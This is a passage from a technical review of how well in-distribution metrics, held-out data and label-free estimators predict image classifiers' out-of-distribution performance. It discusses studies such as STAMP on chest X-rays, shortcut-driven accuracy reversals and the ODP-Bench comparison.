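The measure is near 1 if outputs hardly differ within related pairs but differ a lot between unrelated ones, and 0 if they differ equally in both. Both parts seem necessary. In a test on the Vietnamese X-rays, the correlation with OOD performance had a magnitude of 0.19 for consistency within related pairs, 0.64 for the spread between unrelated pairs, and 0.89 for their ratio.

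For X-rays, the related pairs are consecutive images of the same patient, whether or not the diagnosis changed. For ImageNet models, each related pair is two images from the same class, so the score needs ID labels, as accuracy does. Mahbub and Biswas used 2,000 pairs of each kind, and the calculation takes about 12 seconds per model.

With same-class pairs, the score is partly another measure of accuracy. If a model with accuracy $a$ is always certain and spreads its mistakes over many classes, its outputs agree on a same-class pair mostly when it classifies both images correctly, which happens with probability of about $a^2$. Its outputs almost never agree on an unrelated pair, so the score is about $a^2$ and ranks such models in the same order as accuracy. Real models are less certain, so the score also reflects how their confidence varies within a class. Any information beyond accuracy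 has to come from this variation or from which classes the model confuses.

The results for 27 ImageNet models suggest that there is such information. The partial correlations control for ImageNet accuracy.

| OOD data | Correlation with OOD accuracy | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street, household objects from around the world | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.928 | 0.755 |
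| ImageNet-R | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.905 | 0.662 |

These figures are far higher than the adjusted scores of corruption error or ECE in the 172-pair comparison. Even the lowest is unlikely to be due to chance, although with 27 models its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.84. If ImageNet accuracy correlates equally strongly with the score and with OOD accuracy, the figures imply that accuracy alone correlated with OOD accuracy at about 0.84 on each dataset.

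Failed models did not produce this result, because Mahbub and Biswas excluded every model that needed a temperature above 3 for calibration. The excluded models had an ImageNet accuracy of at most 0.2%, so nobody would have chosen them. They all needed a temperature of at least 5.76, and the remaining models needed at most 1.37, so any threshold between 1.37 and 5.76 would have excluded the same models.

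Differences in pretraining are a more serious concern because they can distort adjusted scores, as described earlier, and the 27 models are public networks from many families. A test on networks with the same pretraining data would settle whether these differences affect the result.

### X-rays and the baselines

In the X-ray study, the other measures compare less favourably with accuracy. The study covers 44 models trained on X-rays from one source, the US National Institutes of Health, and tests them on four other collections. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with OOD AUROC, with source AUROC standing in for ID accuracy.

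| OOD X-rays | Source AUROC | STAMP | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.398 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.869 | 0.851 | 0.212 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.227 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.291 | 0.311 | 0.111 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.237 |

Source AUROC did at least as well as STAMP on the first three collections. The preprint describes STAMP as the best source-only measure on average, but that comparison excludes source AUROC, which the preprint lists as a labelled reference. A team that has trained a model on labelled X-rays can usually measure source AUROC.

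On the RSNA images, where the only task is detecting pneumonia, both measures did poorly. A version of STAMP based only on the models' outputs for pneumonia reached 0.663. A fair comparison would also need source AUROC computed for pneumonia alone.

ECE was a weak predictor throughout. With 44 models, only its correlation on the Vietnamese images is clearly above what chance would produce. Its positive correlation with AUROC is also puzzling, because it means that models with worse calibration did better, unless Mahbub and Biswas reversed the sign.

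STAMP may still be useful in addition to source AUROC. Its correlations with the residuals from the trend line were 0.511 on CheXpert and 0.455 on MIMIC-CXR, slightly higher than on the Vietnamese images. For the Vietnamese images, the partial correlation given earlier implies that the best weighted combination of the two rankings would have a correlation of about 0.90 with OOD AUROC, compared with 0.86 for source AUROC alone. The gain is modest but takes little computation, although a team would need OOD labels to find the right weights.

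The score can also rank individual models badly. It was off by 21 ranks out of 44 for one residual network and by 20 for each of two transformers. The transformers' very high confidence had compressed the differences between their outputs.

The theory behind the score doesn't explain the results. Mahbub and Biswas derive an approximate upper bound on OOD error whose first term is

$$4\times\frac{1-\mathrm{STAMP}}{\mathrm{STAMP}}.$$

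The highest score among the supervised X-ray models was 0.805, which makes this term 0.97. An upper bound of 97% on the error guarantees very little, and for lower scores the term exceeds 100%. The case for STAMP therefore depends on the experiments, which no independent group seems to have repeated yet.

### When a signal chooses the wrong model

A measure can carry information about generalisation and still be a poor way to choose a model. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on biological data, including molecular properties, protein variant fitness and cell responses to drugs. The models are small networks without convolutions that predict numbers instead of classes, so the results may not apply to image classifiers.

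In each repetition, the researchers trained 48 networks with different settings and used each measure to choose one. Their own measure, which they fixed in advance, is the average squared output of the network's internal units on training examples. They derived it from a bound on the curvature of the loss. They also used the curvature in the steepest direction, which is closely related to sharpness. The table's second column is the rank correlation between validation loss and OOD loss, and the other columns give the OOD performance of the chosen networks.

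| Task and performance measure | Validation against OOD loss | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by unit outputs | Chosen by curvature | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility of molecules, mean error (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Drug response, correlation | 0.19 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
| Amylase variants, rank correlation | 0.01 | 0.011 | −0.010 | −0.062 | −0.015 |
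| Hydrophobic Core variants, rank correlation | −0.10 | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.312 |

The researchers' measure roughly matched validation loss on the molecules, where validation loss already worked, and offered no real improvement on the other tasks. They had expected it to help most where validation loss was least predictive of OOD loss. On Hydrophobic Core, a set of protein variants, choosing a network by either measure did slightly worse than choosing at random, even though better networks were available.

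On the molecular tasks, however, the measure did correlate with the gap between training and OOD loss, at about 0.16 to 0.35 after controlling for architecture and learning rate. But OOD loss also depends on training loss, so someone who predicted the gap perfectly could still choose the wrong network.

Combining the measure with validation loss was risky. When Nagarsekar and colleagues added the two rankings together, the combination chose significantly better networks on three of four main tasks but significantly worse ones on Hydrophobic Core. After they removed networks that had failed to learn properly, only one of the three improvements remained significant, while the result on Hydrophobic Core was still significantly worse.

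Hydrophobic Core was hard because its shift changed which kind of network worked best. The training variants all had below-median fitness, and every OOD variant was fitter than all of them. The network with the lowest OOD loss was typically four times as wide as the one selected on validation data, and its learning rate was about twice as high. Among networks with the same architecture, those with higher curvature did better on the OOD data, whereas sharpness measures rest on the idea that lower curvature means better generalization.

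On the amylase data, choosing networks by unit outputs gave a lower mean squared error than choosing by validation loss in all 20 repetitions. But the typical network chosen this way had 99.8% of its internal units inactive and predicted almost the same value for every variant. Inactive units output zero, which gives the best possible score on the unit-output measure. Predicting the training average happened to produce a low squared error under this shift, but a laboratory can't use a constant prediction to choose which variant to test next. Validation loss ranked these networks low, and checking whether their predictions varied would also have revealed the problem.

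## When does in-distribution accuracy mislead?

Models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy, and models with higher ID accuracy can do worse on OOD data. In the 172-pair comparison, Wenzel and colleagues often saw the first problem, but they never saw higher ID accuracy systematically go with lower OOD accuracy. Other researchers have found such reversals on real datasets, for example among models that trained for different lengths of time or had memorised wrong labels. Nobody knows how common reversals are in practice.

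### Four patterns

Wenzel and colleagues drew a scatter plot of ID and OOD accuracy for every dataset pair. Each plot shows up to 108 networks, all trained on the full dataset with every layer fine-tuned. The plots follow four patterns, which depend mostly on the task:

| Pattern | What the plot shows | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | DomainNet, Office-Home, FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1, some pairs in PACS and VLCS |
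| Vertical line | nearly equal ID accuracies, usually close to 100%, with widely spread OOD accuracies | SVIRO, Camelyon17, other pairs in PACS and VLCS |
| Flat line | very low OOD accuracy at every level of ID accuracy | some pairs in Terra Incognita |
| Cloud | both accuracies vary, with no clear relation | other pairs in Terra Incognita |

Wenzel and colleagues attribute the vertical lines to underspecification, where the training data allow several solutions that perform equally well on ID data but not on OOD data. They argue against another possible explanation, that the ID test set is so easy that good and bad networks all score near 100%. In that case, the same networks should do best on every OOD dataset, but the order seemed largely random from one dataset pair to the next.

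A rank correlation does not distinguish well between these patterns. The table below gives five invented models for each pattern. The last column shows the OOD accuracy lost by choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy instead of the one with the highest OOD accuracy.

| Pattern | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 35, 42, 52, 66, 78 | 1 | 0 |
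| Vertical line | 98.9, 99.0, 99.1, 99.2, 99.3 | 88, 62, 75, 91, 70 | 0 | 21 |
| Flat line | 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 10.2, 10.4, 10.1, 10.5, 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cloud | 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 55, 30, 48, 62, 39 | 0 | 23 |

On the vertical line, the ranking by ID accuracy is mostly noise. An accuracy of 99% on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.2 points, twice the difference between neighbouring models, so a new sample of test images could easily reorder them. On the flat line, the correlation depends on tiny differences in OOD accuracy. It could be anywhere from −1 to 1 without affecting which model to choose, because all five are useless on the new data. An average over many pairs, such as the 0.49 for ID error, mixes these cases.

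### A shortcut that reverses the ranking

Higher ID accuracy can accompany lower OOD accuracy if models rely on a feature that predicts the label in ID data but is misleading in OOD data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows that mostly stand on grass and camels that mostly stand on sand. The model may learn to label any animal on grass as a cow.

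Suppose that going by the animal's shape, the core feature, gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. Going by the background, the shortcut, is right 90% of the time on ID images but only 30% of the time on OOD images. If a model uses the background on a share $p$ of the images and the shape on the rest, its accuracies in percent are

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 80 + 10p, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 80 - 50p.$$

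| Share $p$ using the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |

OOD accuracy falls by five points for each extra point of ID accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two is −1. A team that chose by ID accuracy would get the model with the lowest OOD accuracy in the table.

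In-distribution accuracy misleads here only if the shortcut becomes less accurate than the core feature. A smaller drop in the shortcut's accuracy is not enough. If the background were right on 85% of OOD images, OOD accuracy would be $80 + 5p$, and the model that relied on the background most would still be the best choice.

Models also differ in how well they recognise shapes, which can hide the reversal:

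| Accuracy when using shape | Share using the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 | 74% | 62% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 78% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 84% | 60% |

Higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy among models that recognise shapes equally well, but with higher OOD accuracy among models that use the background equally often. Across all four models, the rank correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0. The trend in a scatter plot of the two accuracies therefore depends on how the plotted models differ.

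### Inverse correlations on real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that the 172-pair comparison and similar studies missed reversals because of how they sampled models. Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, where Wenzel and colleagues had found a vertical line. Teney, Oh and colleagues started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had pretrained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten epochs with each of ten new seeds, which gave them 1,000 ordinary models.

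To get more varied models, they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Let $h$ be the frozen network's features for a training image $x$, and let $g_i(h)$ be the largest logit from layer $i$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

If two layers respond to the same changes in the features, their gradients point in similar directions and the product is large. Minimising the penalty together with the usual classification loss therefore pushes the layers towards different features. Training this way produced 24,000 more models.

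Among the ordinary models built on a single pretrained network, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in nearly all cases, although the ID accuracies varied little. The trend was much easier to see among the more varied models, which covered a wider range of ID accuracies. For some pretrained networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

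Teney and colleagues then replotted the same data, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and combining all ten pretrained networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, as in the 172-pair comparison. Differences between the pretrained networks hid the trend within each, much like the differences in shape recognition in the example above. Fixing the number of epochs also removed most of the variation that had produced the trend.

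They looked for the same effect on five other datasets, using standard training and common variations such as balancing the classes. They repeated each run with ten seeds and recorded accuracy after every epoch.

| Data | What changes | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers, in 172 subject categories | time period | clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, two types of bird on two types of background | the usual pairing of bird and background reverses | inverse |
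| CivilComments, toxic and harmless online comments | performance on the worst group of comments | clear trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
| Yearbook portraits, labelled male or female | time period | mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records, used to predict readmission | time period | mostly positive |

These results vary in strength. Waterbirds reverses a shortcut by design, so it can't show how often this happens naturally. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD measure was accuracy in the worst group, which can fall while overall accuracy rises. The plots also highlight the epochs with the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in each run. If these epochs differ, a line between them always slopes downwards, even if the two accuracies are unrelated. The Camelyon17 result doesn't have this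 weakness.

Teney and colleagues also prove that a trade-off can arise in linear regression. A small case shows how. Let the target be $y = x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon$, and let a spurious feature be $x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha\eta$, where $x_{\text{core}}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the core feature has a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. If $\alpha = 1$ on ID data, the best model with both features predicts the average of the two, and its error is

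$$\tfrac14\left(1+\alpha^2\right).$$

The model with both features has an error of 0.5 on ID data, half that of the core-only model. If $\alpha$ rises to 3 on OOD data, its error rises to 2.5. It does worse than the core-only model only when $\alpha^2$ exceeds 3, so a small increase in noise would not reverse the ranking. The general theorem also requires a large enough change in the spurious feature's noise.

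### Which study should a team follow?

The two studies differ mainly in what they conclude from different samples of models. Wenzel and colleagues compared finished networks from nine architectures, with only two lengths of training. They accept that trade-offs may exist, but suspect that these are uncommon on test sets that weren't chosen to make models fail. Their evidence is more relevant to a team choosing between finished networks. The results of Teney and colleagues matter more for a team deciding when to stop training, because OOD accuracy may peak at an earlier epoch than ID accuracy.

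Researchers cannot find a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy if they discard models with less than the best ID accuracy before testing on OOD data. Teney and colleagues give the example of the Spawrious benchmark paper, which reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after every method had been tuned for ID accuracy. All the methods had reached 98–99% on ID data, which left almost no variation in ID accuracy to study.

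Teney and colleagues concede that the frequency of reversals is hard to estimate. They also note that other methods have beaten both their best ID and best OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, so the trade-off holds among the models they trained but isn't an unavoidable property of the dataset.

They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with rising curves under mild shifts, vertical lines and reversals under larger ones, and no transfer under extreme ones. But they call this ordering informal, and the 172-pair comparison gives it little support. Wenzel and colleagues measured the difficulty of a shift by the share of ID accuracy that networks lost, and found no clear relationship between difficulty and the correlation of ID with OOD error. So a team that could estimate the drop in accuracy still would not know whether ID accuracy was a safe guide.

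### Memorised label noise

Wrong training labels can also turn the correlation negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A network can't fit a wrong label using the features that determine the class, so it has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the class. This may do little harm on ID data, but if a shift moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction, their effects add up.

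Their theorem makes this precise for a linear classifier that labels an input positive when its weighted sum, or score, is above zero. Suppose the classifier gives non-zero weights $w_i$ to $m$ nuisance features, and a shift changes only the nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each of the $m$ weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. The average shift $\nu$ pushes against the weights, so that $-\sum_i w_i\nu_i \ge \gamma\sum_i |w_i|$ for some $\gamma>0$.
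3. No positively classified input has a score above $C$, where $C \le \tau\gamma m$.

If the shifts of different features are also independent, with random variation of scale $\sigma$, then the probability that a positively classified input changes class is at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with $\gamma=0.2$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $C=1$. The bound is 0 with 50 nuisance features, which guarantees nothing, but it rises to 86% with 100 features and 99.99% with 200. Many small shifts, each harmless alone, can together overturn almost every positive prediction.

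Label noise does not appear in the theorem, but Sanyal and colleagues show separately, for one type of linear model, that fitting noisy labels can force some nuisance weights to be large. In simulations with 300 features and 20% of labels flipped, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more nuisance features to fit the additional wrong labels. With clean labels, larger training sets raised both.

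The shift in these simulations was unusually harmful because Sanyal and colleagues set its direction from each trained classifier's weights. This resembles an adversarial attack more than a natural change such as a new camera. When they turned the shift away from the worst direction, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy stayed negative up to about 45 degrees and became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. With many features, a shift in a random direction would usually be close to 90 degrees, as in the Gaussian model used to explain the linear trends reported in 2021. The theorem is therefore most relevant where a shortcut leads many models to make the same mistake.

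The experiments on images used such shortcuts. On Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is colour, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated at low levels of label noise and negatively correlated at higher ones. For a test on satellite images, the researchers used a version of FMoW in which 90% of training images followed a fixed pairing of regions with classes. They fine-tuned about 400 convolutional networks of different depths and widths:

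| Training labels | Did the network fit all of them? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | yes | negative |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | no, for example because training stopped early | positive but weaker |

With the label noise kept but the pairing of regions and classes removed, the correlation was almost zero. The reversal on satellite images therefore needed both a shortcut and noisy labels that the network had memorised. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, so these experiments show that the effect is possible on real images, but not that it is common at ordinary noise levels.

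### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Reversals may be rare on public datasets more because of how the datasets are built than because of how shortcuts behave. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks can't test whether a model avoids shortcuts, because their shifts don't make the shortcuts harmful enough. They derive conditions under which a shift can test this reliably, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions, yet on most of the leading benchmarks they do. In a later version of the paper, they call the correlation an artifact of badly specified OOD datasets.

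An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies one such condition: the misleading relation must reverse on OOD data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the example with cows and camels, if the background still indicates the right animal 85% of the time in a benchmark, models would score higher by using it, so the benchmark could not show the benefit of a method that removes the shortcut.

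This argument weakens the case for ID accuracy as a general guide, since the 172 pairs may contain few harmful shortcuts. But it doesn't show that harmful shortcuts are common in practice. If researchers keep only benchmarks without a strong positive correlation, ID accuracy will look unreliable there because of the selection. Such benchmarks would be better for testing methods against shortcuts, but not for estimating how often higher ID accuracy will come with lower OOD accuracy in a hospital or factory.

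A reversal can also affect only part of an OOD dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a gradient-based search for subsets of OOD images on which the positive correlation breaks down. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. Three invented models show how an average can hide them, if 20% of the OOD images have a misleading background:

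| ID accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary OOD images | Accuracy on misleading OOD images | Overall OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| 85% | 78% | 45% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 86% | 30% | 74.8% |

The model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is the best choice overall but the worst on misleading images. If those images show a particular group of patients, the model could fail seriously on that group despite its high overall accuracy.

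A search through enough subsets will find some with a negative correlation by chance. The researchers report that their subsets are semantically coherent, meaning the images in each have something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A stricter test is whether the correlation is also negative for models not used in the search.

### Would another metric have given warning?

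Most ID metrics would not have predicted the reversal in the cow and camel example. Suppose each model reports a confidence of 0.9 when it uses the background and 0.8 when it uses the shape. These confidences match its ID accuracy in each case, so its ECE is 0 whatever its share $p$. With two classes, NLL falls from 0.50 for the model that uses only shape to 0.33 for the model that uses only the background, so it favours the wrong model, as accuracy does. Corruption error could also favour the wrong model, because blur may hide an animal's outline while leaving the grass green.

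In the real data, no other ID metric in the 172-pair comparison predicted OOD error better than ID error did, even on the tasks with vertical lines.

Some ordinary checks can show that ID accuracy is unreliable without showing which model is better. If models differ in accuracy by less than the sampling error, their ranking means little. Training accuracy can reveal memorised noise if a team knows roughly how many labels are wrong. For example, if a manual check finds that 20% of the training labels are wrong, a network that fits every training label must have memorised the mistakes.

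A team that already suspects a particular shortcut can do better by dividing its ID images into those where the shortcut gives the right answer and those where it doesn't. Suppose that shape is equally reliable in both groups. A model that uses the background on a share $p$ of images then has an accuracy of $80+20p$ where the background is right and $80-80p$ where it is wrong. The average of the two is

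$$\frac{(80+20p)+(80-80p)}{2} = 80-30p.$$

This average falls as $p$ rises, so it ranks the models in the same order as OOD accuracy. Ordinary ID accuracy does not rank them this way because the background indicates the correct label in 90% of the images, and those images largely determine the score.

The group where the shortcut fails may be tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested average group accuracy as a way to choose settings for methods that correct shortcuts. On validation data it greatly overestimated performance on test data, and on datasets with more complex shortcuts it sometimes led to the wrong settings. On all but one dataset, the smallest groups had only two examples. A model that is right on 30% of images from such a group has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a team tries 20 such models and their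 results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will get both right.

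## How much does data from another distribution add?

Labelled data from a third source, neither the training source nor the target, can add more than any ID metric does. In the 172-pair comparison, error on this held-out OOD data predicted target error better than ID error did, and it remained predictive after adjustment for ID error. The benefit depends on how similar the third source is to the target. Unlabelled images from the target can also help, but the methods that use them often fail on the same datasets where ID accuracy fails.

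### Labelled data from a third source

Suppose the team with the photographs also has labelled paintings and cartoons. It can fine-tune its nine networks on photographs, measure their error on paintings and cartoons, and use the average to choose a network for sketches. Wenzel and colleagues tested this procedure on every task with at least three datasets. If a task has $D$ datasets, the held-out error of a network that is fine-tuned on dataset $i$ and meant for dataset $j$ is

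$$\mathrm{HeldOut}_{ij} = \frac{1}{D-2}\sum_{k\neq i,j}\mathrm{Err}_k.$$

The average covers two datasets each in PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, four in DomainNet and eight in SVIRO. Camelyon17, FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 each have only one OOD dataset, so none can be held out. The result is therefore based on six of the ten tasks, though these contain 168 of the 172 pairs.

Held-out error predicted target error better than any other metric compared, including ID error, whose average rank correlation was about 0.49. It also added significant information after adjustment for ID error, whereas the adjusted score of corruption error was 0.01. Wenzel and colleagues call it the most reliable of the model selection methods they considered. Held-out data also best predicted the other metrics on the target. For instance, ECE on held-out data predicted target ECE better than ECE on clean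 or corrupted ID images did.

The raw scores may not be fully comparable, because an average over six tasks can differ from an average over ten for reasons unrelated to the metric. The four missing tasks include Camelyon17, where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly. The adjusted score is better evidence because it compares networks within each pair after removing what ID error explains.

### Why the third source has to resemble the target

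The factor analysis suggests why held-out data help. Its second factor appeared only in OOD metrics, so only a measurement on OOD data could capture it. In the earlier invented example, OOD error had loadings of 0.6 and 0.7 on the first two factors and a correlation of 0.54 with ID error. If error on a third dataset has the same two loadings as error on the target, its correlation with target error is

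$$0.6\times0.6 + 0.7\times0.7 = 0.85,$$

and its adjusted score is about 0.66.

But the second factor might be specific to each shift. For example, the ability to handle cartoons might be unrelated to the ability to handle sketches. The two OOD errors would then share only the first factor. Their correlation would be 0.36, lower than the correlation between ID and OOD error, and the adjusted score would be about 0.08. Data from an unrelated shift can therefore predict OOD error less well than ID data does.

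The third source in the 172-pair comparison always belongs to the same task as the target, which favours held-out data. For a SVIRO network meant for one car, the held-out data are simulated images of eight other cars. This is similar to the position of a hospital that has labelled slides from two other hospitals, but not to that of a hospital whose only other labelled images are artificially blurred copies of its own slides.

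Even a small third dataset can separate very different networks. With 300 labelled images, an error rate of 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points. On PACS, the nine architectures' average OOD errors ranged from 33% to 52%, so 300 cartoons would usually distinguish the best architecture from the worst, but not two that rank next to each other.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

A team that starts from public pretrained networks already has one measurement from another distribution, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Developers usually publish it with the weights, so the team usually doesn't have to measure it. In the 172-pair comparison, ImageNet accuracy was related to OOD error on the new tasks, and it was among the strongest predictors after adjustment for ID error.

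However, every network fine-tuned from the same weights has the same ImageNet accuracy, so the metric takes only nine values and can't help choose a learning rate or training length. Its effect also can't be separated from differences in design and pretraining between the nine networks, even with more dataset pairs.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, is a better guide than plain ImageNet accuracy. It added little, because the two were almost perfectly correlated across the nine networks and ranked them in nearly the same order. A network's published score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore little help in choosing a network for satellite images or tissue slides. The result is an average over tasks, so such a score could still help when the target also consists of sketches.

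### Unseen combinations of familiar features

Selecting models for a shift rather than for ID accuracy does not always help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied whether networks recognise new combinations of familiar features, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. They trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets, most of which contain simple or computer-generated scenes labelled with features such as size, shape and colour.

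They controlled the difficulty with a number $c$. Every test image shares at least $c$ labelled features with the most similar training image. With three features, the settings are:

| $c$ | What the test images contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | combinations seen in training | small blue cubes, also present in training |
| 2 | new combinations of three features, but every pair is familiar | small blue cubes, after small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects |
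| 1 | new pairs of familiar features | small cubes, after only large cubes and small balls |
| 0 | new feature values | cubes, after no cubes at all |

Almost every model reached perfect accuracy on familiar combinations, and none generalised properly to new feature values. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with $c$.

Camposampiero and colleagues chose models by accuracy on a random 10% of the training data, which is an in-distribution measurement. They also tried selection metrics designed for new combinations, but these did no better. This seems to conflict with the 172-pair result, and there are several possible explanations.

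New combinations can differ in what they require a network to have learned. A network may learn "small cube" as a single unit instead of learning size and shape separately. It can then recognise a small blue cube if it has seen small cubes in other colours, but it fails if small cubes never appeared in training. A test at $c=1$ would reveal this weakness, but validation at $c=2$ would not. The two kinds of new combination may have little in common in terms of the factors above.

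The held-out datasets in the 172-pair comparison already existed. A team with only one dataset has to keep some combinations out of its training data to test on them, which leaves the network with less variety to learn from.

When almost every model is perfect on familiar combinations, ID accuracy hardly distinguishes between them. A metric could then choose models as well as ID accuracy does and still choose poorly, so the result also doesn't show that ID accuracy was a good guide.

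### What unlabelled target images allow

A team can often collect images from the target distribution but can't afford to label them. Three simple methods use these unlabeled images to estimate a model's accuracy.

The difference of confidences starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} - \left(\mathrm{conf}_{\mathrm{ID}} - \mathrm{conf}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\right).$$

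If a network classifies 90% of photographs correctly and its average confidence falls from 0.92 on photographs to 0.77 on sketches, its estimated accuracy on sketches is 75%.

Garg and colleagues' thresholded confidence method counts confident predictions instead. For the same network, it sets the confidence threshold so that 90% of the photographs exceed it. If 70% of the sketches exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy on sketches is 70%.

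The third method uses agreement between models, the share of images on which two models predict the same class. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can measure it on both photographs and sketches for many pairs of models and fit a line that predicts agreement on sketches from agreement on photographs. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line, and uses it to estimate accuracy on sketches from ID accuracy. If the line has the slope of 0.6 from the earlier Gaussian example, a model with 90% ID accuracy gets an estimate of 78%.

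Because these methods estimate one model's accuracy on one known target, they can help a team decide whether any of its networks is good enough to use. They are not necessarily good at ranking models, since an estimator that is usually within two points can't reliably order networks that are one point apart. An estimator that is ten points too high for every network still ranks them perfectly, because the error is the same for all of them. The simplest version of the agreement method gives the same ranking as ID accuracy, because a rising line preserves the order of the models. Other versions use each model's agreement with the rest, so they can produce a different ranking.

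### How the estimators compare

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten estimators rank models. Their benchmark has 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, two of which contain text. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between an estimator's scores and the models' actual accuracies, and they called an estimator effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The averages and counts below are calculated from their results for five of the ten estimators.

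| Estimator | What it uses | Average correlation | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | share of target images above a confidence threshold | 0.68 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | how often models predict the same class | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | predicted classes on the target compared with ID labels, with a threshold | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | how often the prediction survives small alterations of the image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
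| Difference of confidences | change in average confidence | 0.26 | 5 of 29 |

The last method's low score may be partly due to how the benchmark uses it. Yu and colleagues describe it as scoring models by the difference in confidence alone, without in-distribution accuracy. That difference estimates how much accuracy a model loses, and the model that loses the least isn't necessarily the most accurate.

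Many of the estimators did well on artificial corruptions, the usual test in earlier work. On CIFAR-10-C, nine of the ten were effective. Results on natural shifts varied much more. Nine of the ten tasks in the 172-pair comparison also appear in the benchmark, which allows a rough check of whether the estimators work where ID accuracy doesn't:

| Task | ID and OOD accuracy in the 172-pair comparison | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
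|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | rising curve | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| FMoW | rising curve | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| Office-Home | rising curve | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| DomainNet | rising curve | 0.841 | 0.433 |
| iWildCam | rising curve | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| PACS | rising curve or vertical line | 0.708 | 0.909 |
| VLCS | rising curve or vertical line | 0.472 | 0.777 |
| Terra Incognita | flat line or cloud | 0.370 | 0.422 |
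| Camelyon17 | vertical line | 0.296 | −0.637 |

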